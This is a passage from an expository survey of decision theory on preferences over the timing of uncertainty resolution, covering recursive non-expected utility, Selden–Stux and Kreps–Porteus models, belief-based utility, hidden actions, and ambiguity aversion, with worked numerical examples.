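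Chew and Epstein also conclude that, for risk-averse people, their axioms allow some rank-dependent theories but rule out theories that satisfy betweenness, unless V is a plain average. That conclusion is too strong as it stands. Gul's disappointment rule, published a year later, satisfies betweenness. With linear utility and a positive β, it is also risk-averse and rises by the right amount when every outcome does.

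Chew and Epstein predict what such a person does when she can't bind herself to a plan by treating her as a series of decision makers, one for each date. Each takes the later ones' behaviour as given, so she only makes plans that she will carry out. Chew and Epstein apply this to someone who saves at uncertain returns that are independent over time. Greater risk aversion affects her like a lower return on saving. It makes her consume less today and save more if her elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below one. The effect can go the other way if the elasticity is above one, and her consumption and saving don't change if it is exactly one. Being able to commit herself works like a higher return. Chew and Epstein suggest that preferences of this kind might help explain institutions such as pension plans, which economists often attribute to changing tastes or short-sightedness.

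### Valuing one date at a time

Instead of adding up utility along each path and then dealing with risk, a person could deal with the risk at each date first. Selden (1978), in *A New Representation of Preferences over "Certain x Uncertain" Consumption Pairs*, proposed this for two dates, and Selden and Stux extended it to many dates in the same year. In their dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent model, the value of a plan today is

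u(c₁) + βu(ĉ₂) + β²u(ĉ₃) + …

Here ĉ₂ is the sure amount that is as good as the second date's consumption, given today's odds, and ĉ₃ is the same for the third date. The person calculates both amounts with a separate utility function v, so she can combine any attitude to risk with any attitude to uneven consumption.

In a three-day example, v is the square root, and when there is no risk she adds up consumption across days. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she consumes 100 or nothing on day three. Her certainty equivalent for that day is 25, whether the coin lands on day one, two or three. The formula uses only the probability of each amount on each day, so when she learns the result cannot matter.

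Now suppose the coin lands on day two. After tails, she will receive 64 on day three. After heads, she can choose between 100 at once and 64 on day three. She has no other consumption on those two days.

- If she plans to wait after heads, she gets 64 on day three whatever happens. This plan is worth 64.
- If she plans to take the 100, she has an even chance of 100 on day two, worth 25, and an even chance of 64 on day three, worth 16. This plan is worth 41.

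On day one she plans to wait. Once heads has come up, no risk remains, and she prefers 100 to 64. Her ranking of the two payments after heads therefore depends on whether the tails branch is still possible. If tails paid nothing, she would have planned from the start to take the 100, because that plan would have been worth 25 and waiting would have been worth 16.

The literature on changing tastes distinguishes three ways to deal with such a conflict. A resolute person waits because that was her plan. A naive person plans to wait and then takes the 100. A sophisticated person foresees on day one that she would take it, and would give up as much as 23 that day to bind herself to waiting.

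The example also violates ordinal dominance. Taking the 100 gives her a total of 100 after heads and 64 after tails, while waiting gives her 64 after either. The first plan is better after heads and equal after tails, yet on day one she prefers the second. Chew and Epstein point out that the model generally violates both recursivity and ordinal dominance, whereas their own model gives up only recursivity.

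Because the model treats each date separately, it also cannot distinguish a single coin that settles the payments on every day from a new coin for each day. In the earlier two-day version, a recursion valued the daily coins at about 65 and the single coin at 50, but here both are worth 50. Although Selden and Stux drop conditional independence, their model cannot explain the common-ratio effect either, because the person still evaluates the risks at each date separately, using expected utility.

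### Three properties that conflict

Kubler and colleagues ask when a person can combine time consistency, indifference to timing, and separate attitudes to risk and time. They call her indifferent to timing if she finds a plan as good as the same plan with all its risk resolved at the second date. Her attitudes to risk and time are separate if an economist can choose the utility function for each without restricting the other. None of the standard models has all three properties in general.

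| Model | Time consistent | Indifferent to timing | Separate attitudes to risk and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, added up over dates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epstein–Zin preferences | Yes | Only in the expected utility case | Yes, but together they determine the attitude to timing |
| Chew and Epstein in 1990 | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
| Selden and Stux | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

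Kubler and colleagues show that Selden and Stux's model can have all three if the person faces only plans of a particular kind. In their setting, she decides at each date how much to consume and how to invest the rest in one-period assets. Both of her utility functions are powers or logarithms, so her choices scale with her wealth.

For such a person, they prove that choices are time consistent if and only if the certainty equivalent return on her best portfolio is the same at every point she could have reached by a given date. This return can change from one date to the next, but it can't depend on what has happened so far. The condition holds, for example, when asset returns are independent over time.

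For example, suppose her wealth at the second date is either 200 or 50, with equal odds. Either way, she spends 60% of it and invests the rest at a certainty equivalent return of 10%. If she is rich, she consumes 120 at the second date and the equivalent of 88 later. If she is poor, both amounts are a quarter as large, at 30 and 22. Under the square-root rule, the certainty equivalents at the first date are 67.5 for consumption at the second date and 49.5 for later consumption, which are in the same proportion as 120 and 88. The trade-off between the two dates is therefore the same before and after she learns her wealth, so she has no reason to revise her plan.

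The three-day example does not fit this pattern because its two branches are not proportional. After tails, consumption is possible only on day three, while after heads there is a choice of days.

When the condition on returns holds, a person with Epstein–Zin preferences and the same two utility functions saves and invests in the same way. She may still care about timing, but she cannot choose any of the plans that would reveal it. An economist who sees only her savings and investments therefore cannot tell which preferences she has. In an earlier draft, Kubler and colleagues extend the consistency result to other utility functions. With exponential utility, the result holds for any pattern of risky returns as long as the risk-free rate is not random.

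Real returns probably do not meet the condition, so Kubler and colleagues also measure the loss from violating it. They compare a sophisticated person with a resolute one, judge both by the preferences they share at the first date, and express the difference as a share of consumption. One simulation covers 60 years, with two possible states of the economy and prices that match historical averages and variances for shares and safe assets. With a relative risk aversion of 10, the loss is about 1% or less for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75. For an elasticity of 1.5, the paper reports a loss of about 4% in its introduction but about 7% in its detailed results.

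Kubler and colleagues favour the lower elasticities, citing an estimate of 0.5 to 0.8 from data on consumers' expectations. Models of long-run risk in asset markets often use an elasticity of 1.5. The model is therefore least consistent when applied to long-run risk, where economists would most like to avoid a large preference for early news.

### A recursion that ignores some news

Zhang interprets Selden and Stux's model as narrow bracketing, or dealing with each source of risk on its own. He then proposes a less extreme version. The person evaluates tomorrow's risk separately for each level of consumption she might have today, and replaces it with a certainty equivalent. The value of a lottery over two-day consumption streams is the average, over the possible values x of today's consumption, of

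φ(u(x) + βu(e(x))).

Here e(x) is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's consumption, given that she consumes x today. She calculates it with the utility function φ(u(·)), so u describes her attitude to time and φ adds to her aversion to risk.

Zhang proves that this model separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time and satisfies indifference to timing and recursivity, which he treats as equivalent to time consistency. It is also stationary and reduces to discounted utility when there is no risk. But his lotteries specify only the probabilities of consumption streams, not the dates when news arrives. His recursivity axiom is also weaker than conditional independence. The axiom requires any two branches with the same consumption today to have the same continuation, so it never applies to news that leaves today's consumption unchanged.

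An example shows what this leaves out. Let φ be the square root, and suppose that when there is no risk, the person values consumption by its total over the two days. A fair coin toss determines what she consumes.

- She gets 9 today whatever happens, and tomorrow she gets 40 after heads and nothing after tails. Tomorrow's risk is worth 10 to her, so the lottery is as good as a sure total of 19.
- The heads branch changes to 9.01 today and 39.98 tomorrow. Her consumption today now reveals how the coin fell, so she compares totals of 48.99 and 9. The lottery is as good as a sure total of about 25.

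The first heads branch is slightly better on its own, with a total of 49 instead of 48.99, but much worse as part of the lottery. Conditional independence therefore fails. Continuity also fails, because a change of a few hundredths in consumption makes the value jump. The person is formally indifferent to timing, but she would gladly change today's consumption slightly so that it reflects the news.

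Zhang acknowledges that the model gives up continuity and the ordinary independence axiom, except where it reduces to expected utility. It also generally violates ordinal dominance. In the first version of the example, moving the sure 9 from today to tomorrow leaves the totals after heads and tails at 49 and 9 but raises the value from 19 to 25. He compares such violations to behavior in experiments where people consider two gambles separately and choose a combination worse than another available to them.

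He conjectures that his model could explain asset prices about as well as Epstein–Zin preferences, without implying that people would pay for early news. The argument relies on the discontinuity. When relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity, the person can slightly change her consumption at points where it would otherwise not reflect the news, and so get close to the value an Epstein–Zin investor gets from the same plan.

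## Let beliefs or hidden plans matter

The theories so far describe how a person values a ticket, but not what she feels or does while she holds it. Two further explanations do. In the first, her beliefs about the outcome give her pleasure or distress while she waits. In the second, she has to make another choice, which the observer doesn't see, before she knows the outcome. Either can make an otherwise ordinary expected utility maximiser appear to violate the axioms, because the formal lotteries leave out something she cares about.

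### Liking information without a recursion

Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998), in *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, study people who like information for its own sake, and assume neither conditional independence nor expected utility. In the notation used here, such a person never loses when one branch splits into two more informative ones:

λ[αT(q) + (1 − α)T(r)] + (1 − λ)R ≽ λT(αq + (1 − α)r) + (1 − λ)R.

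On the left, she learns at the first stage whether she holds q or r, while on the right she has to wait. Grant and colleagues characterise the preference for learning earlier by a substitution property, which they compare to a love of risk over several goods. A ticket is a list of probabilities, much as a shopping basket is a list of quantities. Splitting a branch replaces one list with a gamble between two lists that average to it.

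The inequality has to hold for every R. If first-stage independence held, checking the case with no other branches would be enough. Conditional independence is too weak to justify checking only that case, because it compares only sure tickets.

For smooth preferences, Grant and colleagues give a test that uses derivatives. They add a very small chance of a ticket for p to a lottery Q and measure how much the value changes. This change must be a convex function of p for every Q. For Kreps–Porteus preferences, the function is always f(U(p)) plus a constant, so the test only requires f to be convex. Without conditional independence, the function can vary with Q, and so can its ranking of two tickets.

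An example in the paper shows that someone can like information and satisfy conditional independence without following expected utility. But an earlier version, *Preference for Information* (1996), finds a restriction on smooth recursive preferences that follow either rank-dependent utility or betweenness. Someone with such preferences who likes information can depart from the Kreps–Porteus form at no more than one stage.

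### Utility from beliefs

A belief can affect a person in two ways. She may enjoy or dread it for as long as she holds it, whatever she believed before, or she may react to the change when news arrives. Dillenberger and Raymond (2019), in *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, allow for both. For a two-stage lottery, additive utility from beliefs has the form

V(Q) = E[u(x)] + Σᵢ λᵢ n₁(ρ(Q), pᵢ) + Σᵢ λᵢ Σₓ pᵢ(x) n₂(pᵢ, x).

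The first term is ordinary expected utility. In the second, n₁ is what she feels when her beliefs move from the initial odds ρ(Q) to the ticket pᵢ. In the third, n₂ is what she feels when her beliefs move from the ticket to the actual prize x.

Dillenberger and Raymond prove that suitable relaxations of independence characterise this class, along with two special cases in which only the level of each period's beliefs matters. The formula shows why some relaxation is necessary. Mixing a lottery with something else usually changes the initial odds, and with them the feelings on every branch. How much of first-stage independence survives depends on n₁:

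- In general, independence holds for P, Q and R that all have the same final odds, because mixing them leaves the initial odds alone.
- If only levels matter, n₁ is the sum of one part for the initial odds and another for the ticket. P and Q must still have the same final odds, but R can be anything.
- If n₁ depends only on the ticket, independence holds for every first-stage mixture.

In the last case, each ticket has a fixed value w(p) and the person averages these values over the first-stage draw. Conditional independence then holds, so these preferences are recursive as well as belief-based. They include all Kreps–Porteus preferences, for which w(p) = f(U(p)).

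Reactions to news can take a person outside this overlap. Suppose winning 100 has a utility of 100. At each stage she also gains utility equal to any rise in her expectations, and loses 2.5 times any fall. Ticket b has a 0.2 chance of winning 100.

- With b alone, she starts out expecting 20. Winning raises her expectations by 80, and losing lowers them by 20, which hurts like 50. The ticket is worth 20 + 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 50, or −4, so she would rather have nothing.
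- Now let a coin toss today give her either 100 for sure or b. She starts out expecting 60, and the compound lottery is worth 18.
- If the bad branch holds nothing instead of b, she starts out expecting 50, and the compound lottery is worth 12.5.

She wants b on the bad branch although she would refuse it on its own, so conditional independence fails. On that branch, b makes the first toss less disappointing, because her expectations fall by 40 instead of 50.

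*Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) includes a case in which someone who learns the result gradually, and is averse enough to losses, prefers no chance of a prize to a free 1% chance. That preference might describe a person who can't bear to get her hopes up, but few people would defend it as good judgement.

Under the same rule, the early, gradual and late lotteries are worth 12.5, 3.5 and 12.5. Disappointment aversion gives the same ranking, so we can't tell from these three lotteries alone whether a person satisfies conditional independence.

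Her attitude to gradual news changes if large pieces of news affect her less than proportionally. Let a rise or fall in expectations count as the square root of its size, with no extra weight on losses. Two new versions of the coin toss for 100 are useful here:

- With good news in pieces, the first stage either raises her chance from 50% to 75% or ends it.
- With bad news in pieces, the first stage either lowers her chance to 25% or makes her certain of winning.

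Early resolution gives her average news utility of zero. Good news in pieces gives her about 2, because two rises of 25 please her more than one rise of 50. Bad news in pieces gives her about −2. *Dynamic Information Design* proves that, under certain conditions, the best schedule for such a person delivers good news gradually and bad news all at once, even if she also dislikes losses more than she likes gains. In Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's model of suspense and surprise, people enjoy any large movement in their beliefs, whether the news is good or bad, so hearing everything at once is the worst schedule for them.

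### High and low points along the way

In *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2021) describe a prospect as a random path of a person's beliefs. Her beliefs at each date are a lottery over the final prize, and today's odds are the average of tomorrow's possible odds. Independence still applies to mixtures of random paths, but the value of a path need not be the sum of separate values for each date.

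Their main special case gives extra weight to the best and worst moments. They took the idea from psychological work by Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people looking back on an experience remember its extremes and neglect how long it lasted. In the simplest version, a path is worth

H × peak + L × trough + (1 − H − L) × average,

where the peak and trough are her highest and lowest expected utilities along the path and the average is over dates. She values a random path by the expected value of this formula. Including the moment before the first draw, the versions of the coin toss for 100 compare as follows.

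| Version | Expected peak | Expected trough |
|---|---|---|
| Early or late resolution | 75 | 25 |
| Gradual resolution | 78 | 22 |
| Good news in pieces | 79.2 | 25 |
| Bad news in pieces | 75 | 20.8 |

The average over dates has an expected value of 50 in every row, so only the peaks and troughs matter. She savours partial good news if H is positive, and would rather not get her hopes up if it is negative. She dreads partial bad news if L is positive, and enjoys a comeback if it is negative. With H and L both at 0.2, she likes good news in pieces, dislikes bad news in pieces and doesn't mind the gradual lottery, where the two effects cancel out.

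The other branches affect her initial expectations, so they can also change how she ranks two tickets. Let H be 0.2 and L be zero. An even chance of 100 is worth 55 to her, so she prefers it to 54 for sure. Now put each ticket on a branch with a probability of 0.1, and let the other branch pay 100. The compound lottery is worth 95.95 with the even chance and 96.23 with the sure 54, so she now prefers the sure 54. Winning the even chance by itself raises her from an expected 50 to 100, but when it is on the branch she already expects about 95, so winning raises her only slightly.

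Gul and colleagues use the formula to find the most enjoyable way to tell an employee whether she is productive. If H is positive and L is not negative, the best schedule is "up or out", meaning that she is either promoted or dismissed at each date. Each promotion multiplies the probability that she is productive by the same factor. With three dates and an initial probability of 25%, the first promotion raises it to 50% and the second to 100%.

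The formula can also produce the ostrich effect, in which investors check their accounts after good news and avoid them after bad. Suppose a person's belief starts at 50%, and each signal is right 80% of the time. After one good signal her belief is 80%, and a second signal would move it to about 94% or back to 50%, so she might reach a new peak but not a new trough. After one bad signal, she might reach a new trough but not a new peak. If H and L are both positive, she therefore wants the second signal only if the first was good.

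In this model, a person can like news without always wanting more of it sooner. Gul and colleagues call her curious if she is never better off without the news, and information seeking if she always prefers to know more at every date. In the peak-trough model, someone with a positive H can be curious, but an information seeker must have both H and L equal to zero.

### A choice the observer does not see

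In the second explanation, news is useful because it helps the person make a decision before the final draw, such as where to live, what to buy or how to prepare, and not because she values beliefs in themselves. Kreps and Porteus suggested this reading of the preferences in their model in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (1979), and Ergin and Sarver extend it to a broader class.

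When each branch holds a single ticket and the person knows her own tastes, Ergin and Sarver's formula becomes

V(Q) = Σᵢ λᵢ maxₐ [U(pᵢ, a) − c(a)],

where a is the hidden action, c(a) is its cost and U(pᵢ, a) is the expected utility of the ticket given the action. She chooses the action after the first draw and before the second. Their full model also lets her be unsure of her future tastes, so she may value having several options to choose from later.

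In the version that corresponds to Kreps and Porteus, the action multiplies the expected utility of every ticket by the same amount. It changes how much is at stake, but not how she ranks the tickets. The earlier example with f(z) = z² fits this description, because

z² = maxₐ (2az − a²).

We can think of a as her preparation for success. Her payoff is 2az − a², where z is her expected utility, so her best choice is a = z. If the coin toss is resolved late, z is 5, so she prepares at level 5 and gets 25. If it is resolved early, she prepares at level 10 after a win and not at all after a loss, which gives her 100 or 0, and 50 on average. The same construction works for every convex f, since a convex curve is the upper edge of a family of straight lines. An apparent taste for early news may therefore just reflect ordinary planning.

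### Booking a trip before or after the first draw

A hidden action can also change the relative value of the prizes. Mark Machina studied this more general case in 1984. Suppose the person in the running example can book a trip that she can't cancel. The table gives her utility for each result.

| | Wins nothing | Wins 3,000 | Wins 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the trip | −5 | 10 | 11 |
| Does not book | 0 | 6 | 8 |

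First, let all four lotteries resolve at the second stage, so that she has to decide about the trip without knowing the result.

| Lottery | Expected utility if she books | If she does not | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 for sure | 10 | 6 | Books |
| B: 0.8 chance of 4,000 | 7.8 | 6.4 | Books |
| C: 0.25 chance of 3,000 | −1.25 | 1.5 | Does not book |
| D: 0.2 chance of 4,000 | −1.8 | 1.6 | Does not book |

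She prefers A to B and D to C. An observer who sees only the prizes will conclude that she violates second-stage independence, yet she has maximised expected utility throughout. A is attractive because she can book without risking regret, and in C and D the odds are too poor to make booking worthwhile.

In C′ and D′, a first draw gives her a 0.25 chance of a ticket for A or B and otherwise nothing. Her opinion of C′ and D′ depends on when she has to book.

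| When she books | Value of C′ | Value of D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Between the draws | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| Before the first draw | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If she can wait until after the first draw, she books only if she gets the ticket. C′ is then worth a quarter of the value of A, and D′ a quarter of the value of B, so she ranks C′ and D′ the same way she ranks A and B. Conditional independence holds for any action chosen between the stages, because on each branch she picks the best action for that branch alone.

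If she has to book before the first draw, she must make the same decision for both branches. She will probably get nothing, so she doesn't book the trip, and without the trip B is better than A. She now prefers D′ to C′ although she prefers A to B when choosing between them directly, so conditional independence fails. Reduction holds because she learns nothing before deciding whether to book, and only the final odds affect her decision.

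The person who books early therefore behaves like the people in the previous section who keep reduction and drop conditional independence. The other branch matters to her for a practical reason. She will have to pay for the trip on either branch, so the other branch affects whether she should book it.

### When finding out takes effort

The hidden action can be making up one's mind. In an example from Ergin and Sarver, a student has to rank two schools, a and b, before she knows whether both will admit her. She is guaranteed a place at a, but a place at b depends on how another student ranks the schools. Suppose each school is equally likely to be the better one for her, and the better one is worth 1 and the other 0. She can find out which is better, but doing so lowers her payoff by 0.2, and there is an even chance that she will be able to choose between them.

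If she first learns whether she has a choice, she investigates only when she has one. Her average payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If she has to submit her ranking without knowing, investigating is still worthwhile, but it lowers her payoff by 0.2 even when the answer turns out to be useless. Her average payoff is then 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55.

This matters for how a school authority should run admissions. If students want early results because they have to find housing, the authority can help by running the same procedure sooner. An earlier date won't help if they want to avoid ranking schools they cannot get into, but asking students in turn could, because the later ones would know which schools were still open to them.

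Pennesi (2015) isolates this motive in *Costly information acquisition and the temporal resolution of uncertainty*. In his setting, a person chooses what to learn about an uncertain event before picking an action from a menu. He proves that, given some standard axioms, costly learning is equivalent to a preference for early resolution that disappears when each menu contains only one action. In that case, she has no reason to investigate because learning can't change what she does. Every branch of the compound lotteries used here holds a single ticket, so the effort of deciding can't explain a preference about timing, though another hidden action, such as booking the trip, can.

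### Telling the two explanations apart

Ergin and Sarver prove that a hidden action can represent the preferences of anyone who likes early resolution and satisfies first-stage independence, continuity and monotonicity (in their model, extra options never hurt). A person who meets these conditions may really be enjoying her beliefs, but no choice within the model would reveal it. Ergin and Sarver suggest that anticipating a level of consumption could itself count as a hidden action. To tell beliefs from hidden plans, we need choices that break one of the conditions, or evidence about the plans themselves.

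A dislike of partial news is one such choice. If a person picks a hidden action in her own interest between the stages, moving information forward can't hurt her, because she can ignore it. She therefore ranks early resolution at least as high as gradual, and gradual at least as high as late. Anyone who strictly prefers late resolution to gradual must have some other motive, such as aversion to bad news or disappointment aversion. In the running example, the person who books between the draws values D′ at 1.95 and D at 1.6, whereas under Dillenberger's theory D′ is worse than D. An earlier version of Ergin and Sarver's paper, *A Subjective Model of Temporal Preferences*, covers some preferences for late resolution. These overlap with models of caution about unknown probabilities, so the "action" in this version is harder to interpret as a plan.

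A person who expects anxiety to change her ranking of lotteries as the draw approaches may pay to commit herself early. Ergin and Sarver's monotonicity axiom rules out paying to have fewer options, so this behavior is also evidence against a hidden plan.

Past beliefs provide another test. Suppose two people both have a 50% chance today, but yesterday one had an 80% chance and the other had 20%. If all their plans are still open, the hidden-action model predicts that they will have the same demand for news. In Gul and colleagues' model, their demand can differ because it depends on how far each person's current belief is from her past high and low.

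Gul and colleagues also describe a medical case that could help. A patient has genetic screening for a cancer risk on 1 October and will get the results on the afternoon of the 15th. The screening works only in people with a certain blood enzyme, and she can be tested for it on the 8th or on the morning of the 15th. The enzyme test gives no information about her health, only about whether the screening results will be informative. Since her beliefs about her health are the same either way, Gul and colleagues' model requires her to be indifferent between the two dates. But a patient with a decision to make might well prefer the 8th, because she would then know whether to wait a week for the results or decide right away.

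Kreps–Porteus preferences also allow her to prefer the 8th. But they require anyone who is indifferent about the date of the enzyme test to be indifferent between getting all the results on the 8th and getting them all on the 15th. They therefore rule out a patient who wants her diagnosis early but doesn't care when she has the enzyme test, whereas the belief model allows for her.

The most direct approach is to change the plan. If the person in the running example could cancel her trip for free after the second draw, she would lose her practical reason for wanting early news. Any remaining preference would have to come from her feelings about the wait or from some other plan. Beliefs and plans can also matter together. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) models a person who chooses what to learn. Learning changes her beliefs and helps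 her make a decision, and it also affects how much she values the outcomes.

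## Does dropping expected utility force a preference about timing?

Conditional independence and reduction together imply expected utility, so a person who keeps conditional independence but departs from expected utility must give up reduction. She must then care about the timing of some news, but not necessarily all of it. Under the disappointment rule, for example, a coin toss is worth the same whether it is resolved early or late, and only gradual resolution is worse. Several theorems restrict which timing preferences can accompany which departures from expected utility.

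### News about equally good continuations

Chew and Epstein derive expected utility from consistency and complete indifference to timing. They then ask what remains if the person is indifferent only in some cases. Quasi-timing indifference requires her to find an early toss between two continuations m and m′ as good as a late one only when she will find m and m′ equally good tomorrow. For example, it requires a student waiting to hear which of two equally attractive schools has made him an offer to be indifferent between finding out early and finding out late.

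Their Theorem 2 shows that a person who satisfies continuity, consistency and quasi-timing indifference, and who prefers a higher chance of the larger of two sums, must obey betweenness for tomorrow's risks. To see why, suppose that m and m′ are equally good tomorrow.

1. By consistency, an early toss between m′ and m is as good today as an early toss between m and m, which is just m for sure.
2. By quasi-timing indifference, a late toss between m′ and m is as good as the early one.
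3. The late mixture is therefore as good today as m, and by consistency it is as good tomorrow.

So a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them. To get full independence, the same steps would have to work with any third lottery r in place of the second m. But r may be better or worse than m′, and then the weaker axiom does not apply.

Rank-dependent utility violates betweenness unless it is expected utility, so a person who uses it has to care about news of this kind. In the earlier example, the rule that squares probabilities gives the same value, 50, to a sure 50 and to a 0.707 chance of 100. An early toss between the two is worth 50 to her, but a late toss is worth only 43. She would pay to find out sooner which one she holds, even though she values them equally.

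The preferences in Theorem 2 have a common form. The value v of a lottery m solves

Σₓ m(x)φ(x, v) = 0,

where φ(x, v) measures how far the prize x lies above or below the standard v. Each lottery sets its own standard. Disappointment aversion is the case in which shortfalls count for more than gains of the same size.

### The timing premium

For continuations that are not equally good, Chew and Epstein use the timing premium introduced earlier. If an early chance α of the better continuation is as good as a late chance β of it, the premium is

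π = [β/(1 − β)] / [α/(1 − α)] − 1.

A negative premium means that the person would accept worse odds in order to wait.

Let g and b be the two tickets from the gradual lottery. Under the disappointment rule with double weight, for example, an even toss between them today is worth 29.6. A late toss is worth the same if it gives her g with probability 3/7. The odds of g are then 0.75 instead of 1, so the premium is −0.25. She would give up a quarter of her odds of g to avoid learning today which ticket she holds.

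Chew and Epstein consider three alternative assumptions about the premium. Each, together with continuity and consistency, determines the form of the person's preferences over tomorrow's risks.

| Assumption about the premium | Rule for tomorrow's risks |
|---|---|
| It always exists | Betweenness (Theorem 2 again) |
| It always exists and, for given continuations, does not depend on α | Weighted utility (Theorem 3) |
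| It always exists and depends on the continuations only through how good they will be tomorrow | Expected utility (Theorem 4) |

The rule that squares probabilities fails the existence requirement. Under this rule, every late mixture of the sure 50 and the 0.707 chance of 100 is worth less than the early toss, so there is no premium to measure.

Weighted utility is a special case of betweenness in which each prize has a weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x). The value of a lottery m is

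Σₓ m(x)w(x)u(x) / Σₓ m(x)w(x).

To see where the weights come from, suppose again that m and m′ are equally good tomorrow, and let r be a third lottery. By consistency, learning early whether she faces m (with probability α) or r is as good for a person as learning early whether she faces m′ (with the same probability) or r. Each early mixture has an equally good late mixture, found by multiplying the odds of m against r by one factor and the odds of m′ against r by another. If the premium does not depend on α, neither do these factors. The person can therefore replace m with m′ in a late mixture with r and keep it equally good by multiplying the odds by a fixed number. This number is the ratio of the average weights in m and m′ under weighted utility, and it is always one under expected utility.

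With only two prizes, the double-weight rule is a weighted utility, and the premium for g over b is −0.25 at every α. With three prizes, the premium can vary. Let m be 100 for sure and m′ an even chance of 60 or nothing. The premium is then −0.25 when α is 0.5 and about −0.15 when α is 0.9. It changes because the early lottery is worth 46.7 in the first case and 85.5 in the second, so a prize of 60 goes from being better than expected to being a disappointment. Disappointment aversion therefore meets the condition in Theorem 2 but not, in general, the one in Theorem 3.

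To see why Theorem 4 holds, suppose that m and n are equally good tomorrow, and so are m′ and n′. By consistency, an early toss between m and m′ is as good as the same toss between n and n′. If the premium depends only on how good the continuations are, the same chance β makes a late toss as good as the early one in both cases. The late mixture βm + (1 − β)m′ is then as good as βn + (1 − β)n′. Replacing lotteries with equally good ones therefore leaves the value of the mixture unchanged, as independence requires.

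The premium can still be positive, negative or zero. Kreps–Porteus preferences also allow this, but they usually fail the condition in Theorem 3. In the earlier example with f(z) = z², the premium for 100 over nothing is about 1.4 when α is 0.5 but 2 when α is 0.25.

By the contrapositive of Theorem 4, if someone departs from expected utility tomorrow and has a timing premium at all, the premium must sometimes differ between two pairs of continuations whose corresponding members are equally good to her. Under the double-weight rule, for example, g is worth 66.7 and b is worth 11.1. The premium for g over b is −0.25, but the premium for a sure 66.7 over a sure 11.1 is zero. Her timing premium depends on how much risk is left after the news, as well as on how good the news is.

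### Early all at once, or earlier at every point

Economists use "a preference for early resolution" for several different attitudes:

- **One-shot early resolution.** The person would rather learn the whole outcome at the first stage than learn it all at the second.
- **Some news over none.** She finds every compound lottery at least as good as a late-resolving lottery with the same final odds.
- **More news at every point.** She never loses when one branch splits into more informative ones, whatever the other branches hold.

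Stanca makes the last idea precise using garbling. One lottery is less informative than another if its early news is a noisy version of the other's. Under Kreps–Porteus preferences, a person with a convex f has all three attitudes, and she cannot have one without the others. Other recursive preferences allow her to have some without the others. If she gives disappointments double weight, she is indifferent to whether all the uncertainty resolves early or late, but she prefers no early news to partial news. If she gives them half weight, she prefers partial early news to none, but she also prefers it to complete early news. The gradual lottery is worth 70.4 to her, compared with 66.7 for early resolution.

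The running example shows that departing from expected utility can conflict with wanting more news at every point. D′ differs from T(D) only in that the person learns at the first stage whether she can still win. Yet if she chooses A and D, and uses one rule at both stages, D′ is worse than D, so she prefers no news to partial news.

If she uses the same rule at both stages, more news at every point is possible only under expected utility:

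1. If more news never hurts, gradual resolution is at least as good as late resolution, and early resolution is at least as good as gradual.
2. With one rule for both stages, early and late resolution are equally good.
3. Gradual resolution lies between two equally good lotteries, so it is as good as both.
4. This holds for every compound lottery, so reduction holds, and with conditional independence it implies expected utility.

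Step 2 does not apply to a person who uses different rules at different stages. However, Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000) show in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-expected Utility Models* that if she weakly prefers early resolution, recursive betweenness and recursive rank-dependent utility "almost reduce" to the Kreps–Porteus form. "Almost" allows for the one stage at which, according to their earlier work, she may still depart from that form.

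One such person uses expected utility at the second stage, valuing tickets by their average prize, but uses the half-weight rule, which is not expected utility, at the first. The coin toss for 100 is worth 50 to her if it resolves late, 60 if it resolves gradually and 66.7 if it resolves early. Extra news spreads out the values of the tickets she might hold without changing their average, and such a spread never lowers value under the half-weight rule. She therefore likes more news at every point, even though she does not have Kreps–Porteus preferences.

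### When nobody knows the odds

So far every lottery has had known probabilities. Economists say that a person faces ambiguity when she cannot settle on a single probability, as with a bet on an urn whose contents she does not know. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, asks whether aversion to ambiguity also forces a preference about timing. He uses the recursion

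Vₜ = u(cₜ) + βI(Vₜ₊₁),

where β is now the discount factor. The function I turns tomorrow's uncertain value into an equally good sure value, and so contains both the person's beliefs and her attitude to ambiguity.

A person might prefer a bet on tomorrow's urn to a bet on the next day's because she trusts tomorrow's urn more. To exclude this motive, Strzalecki assumes that each day has a new urn and that she has the same beliefs about each one. The person considers a bet that pays the day after tomorrow. The utility of the payment, ξ, depends on the draw, while the utility of tomorrow's consumption, k, is certain.

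- If the draw happens tomorrow, her value tomorrow will be k + βξ. She doesn't know ξ today, so this is worth I(k + βξ) to her.
- If the draw happens the day after, she will still face the bet tomorrow. Her value then will be k + βI(ξ), whatever happens in between.

She never prefers the later draw if I(k + βξ) is always at least k + βI(ξ), and she is indifferent if the two are always equal. Equality means that adding a constant to every outcome raises I by that constant and multiplying every outcome by β multiplies I by β. Strzalecki proves that, among the ambiguity-averse models he studies, only maxmin expected utility has both properties. The table compares it with the other common models.

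| Model | How it values an uncertain prospect | Attitude to an earlier draw |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Takes the lowest expected utility over a fixed set of probabilities | Indifferent |
| Variational preferences | Adds a penalty to each expected utility, larger for less plausible probabilities, and takes the lowest total | Never worse; indifferent only in the maxmin case |
| Multiplier preferences | Variational, with a penalty that grows with distance from one reference probability | Never worse |
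| Confidence preferences | Divides each expected utility by the person's confidence in that probability and takes the lowest result | Never worse if utility cannot be negative |
| Second-order expected utility | Transforms the utility in each state by a concave function φ, then averages with one probability | Depends on φ |
| Smooth ambiguity preferences | Transforms the expected utility under each probability by φ, then averages over the probabilities | Depends on φ |

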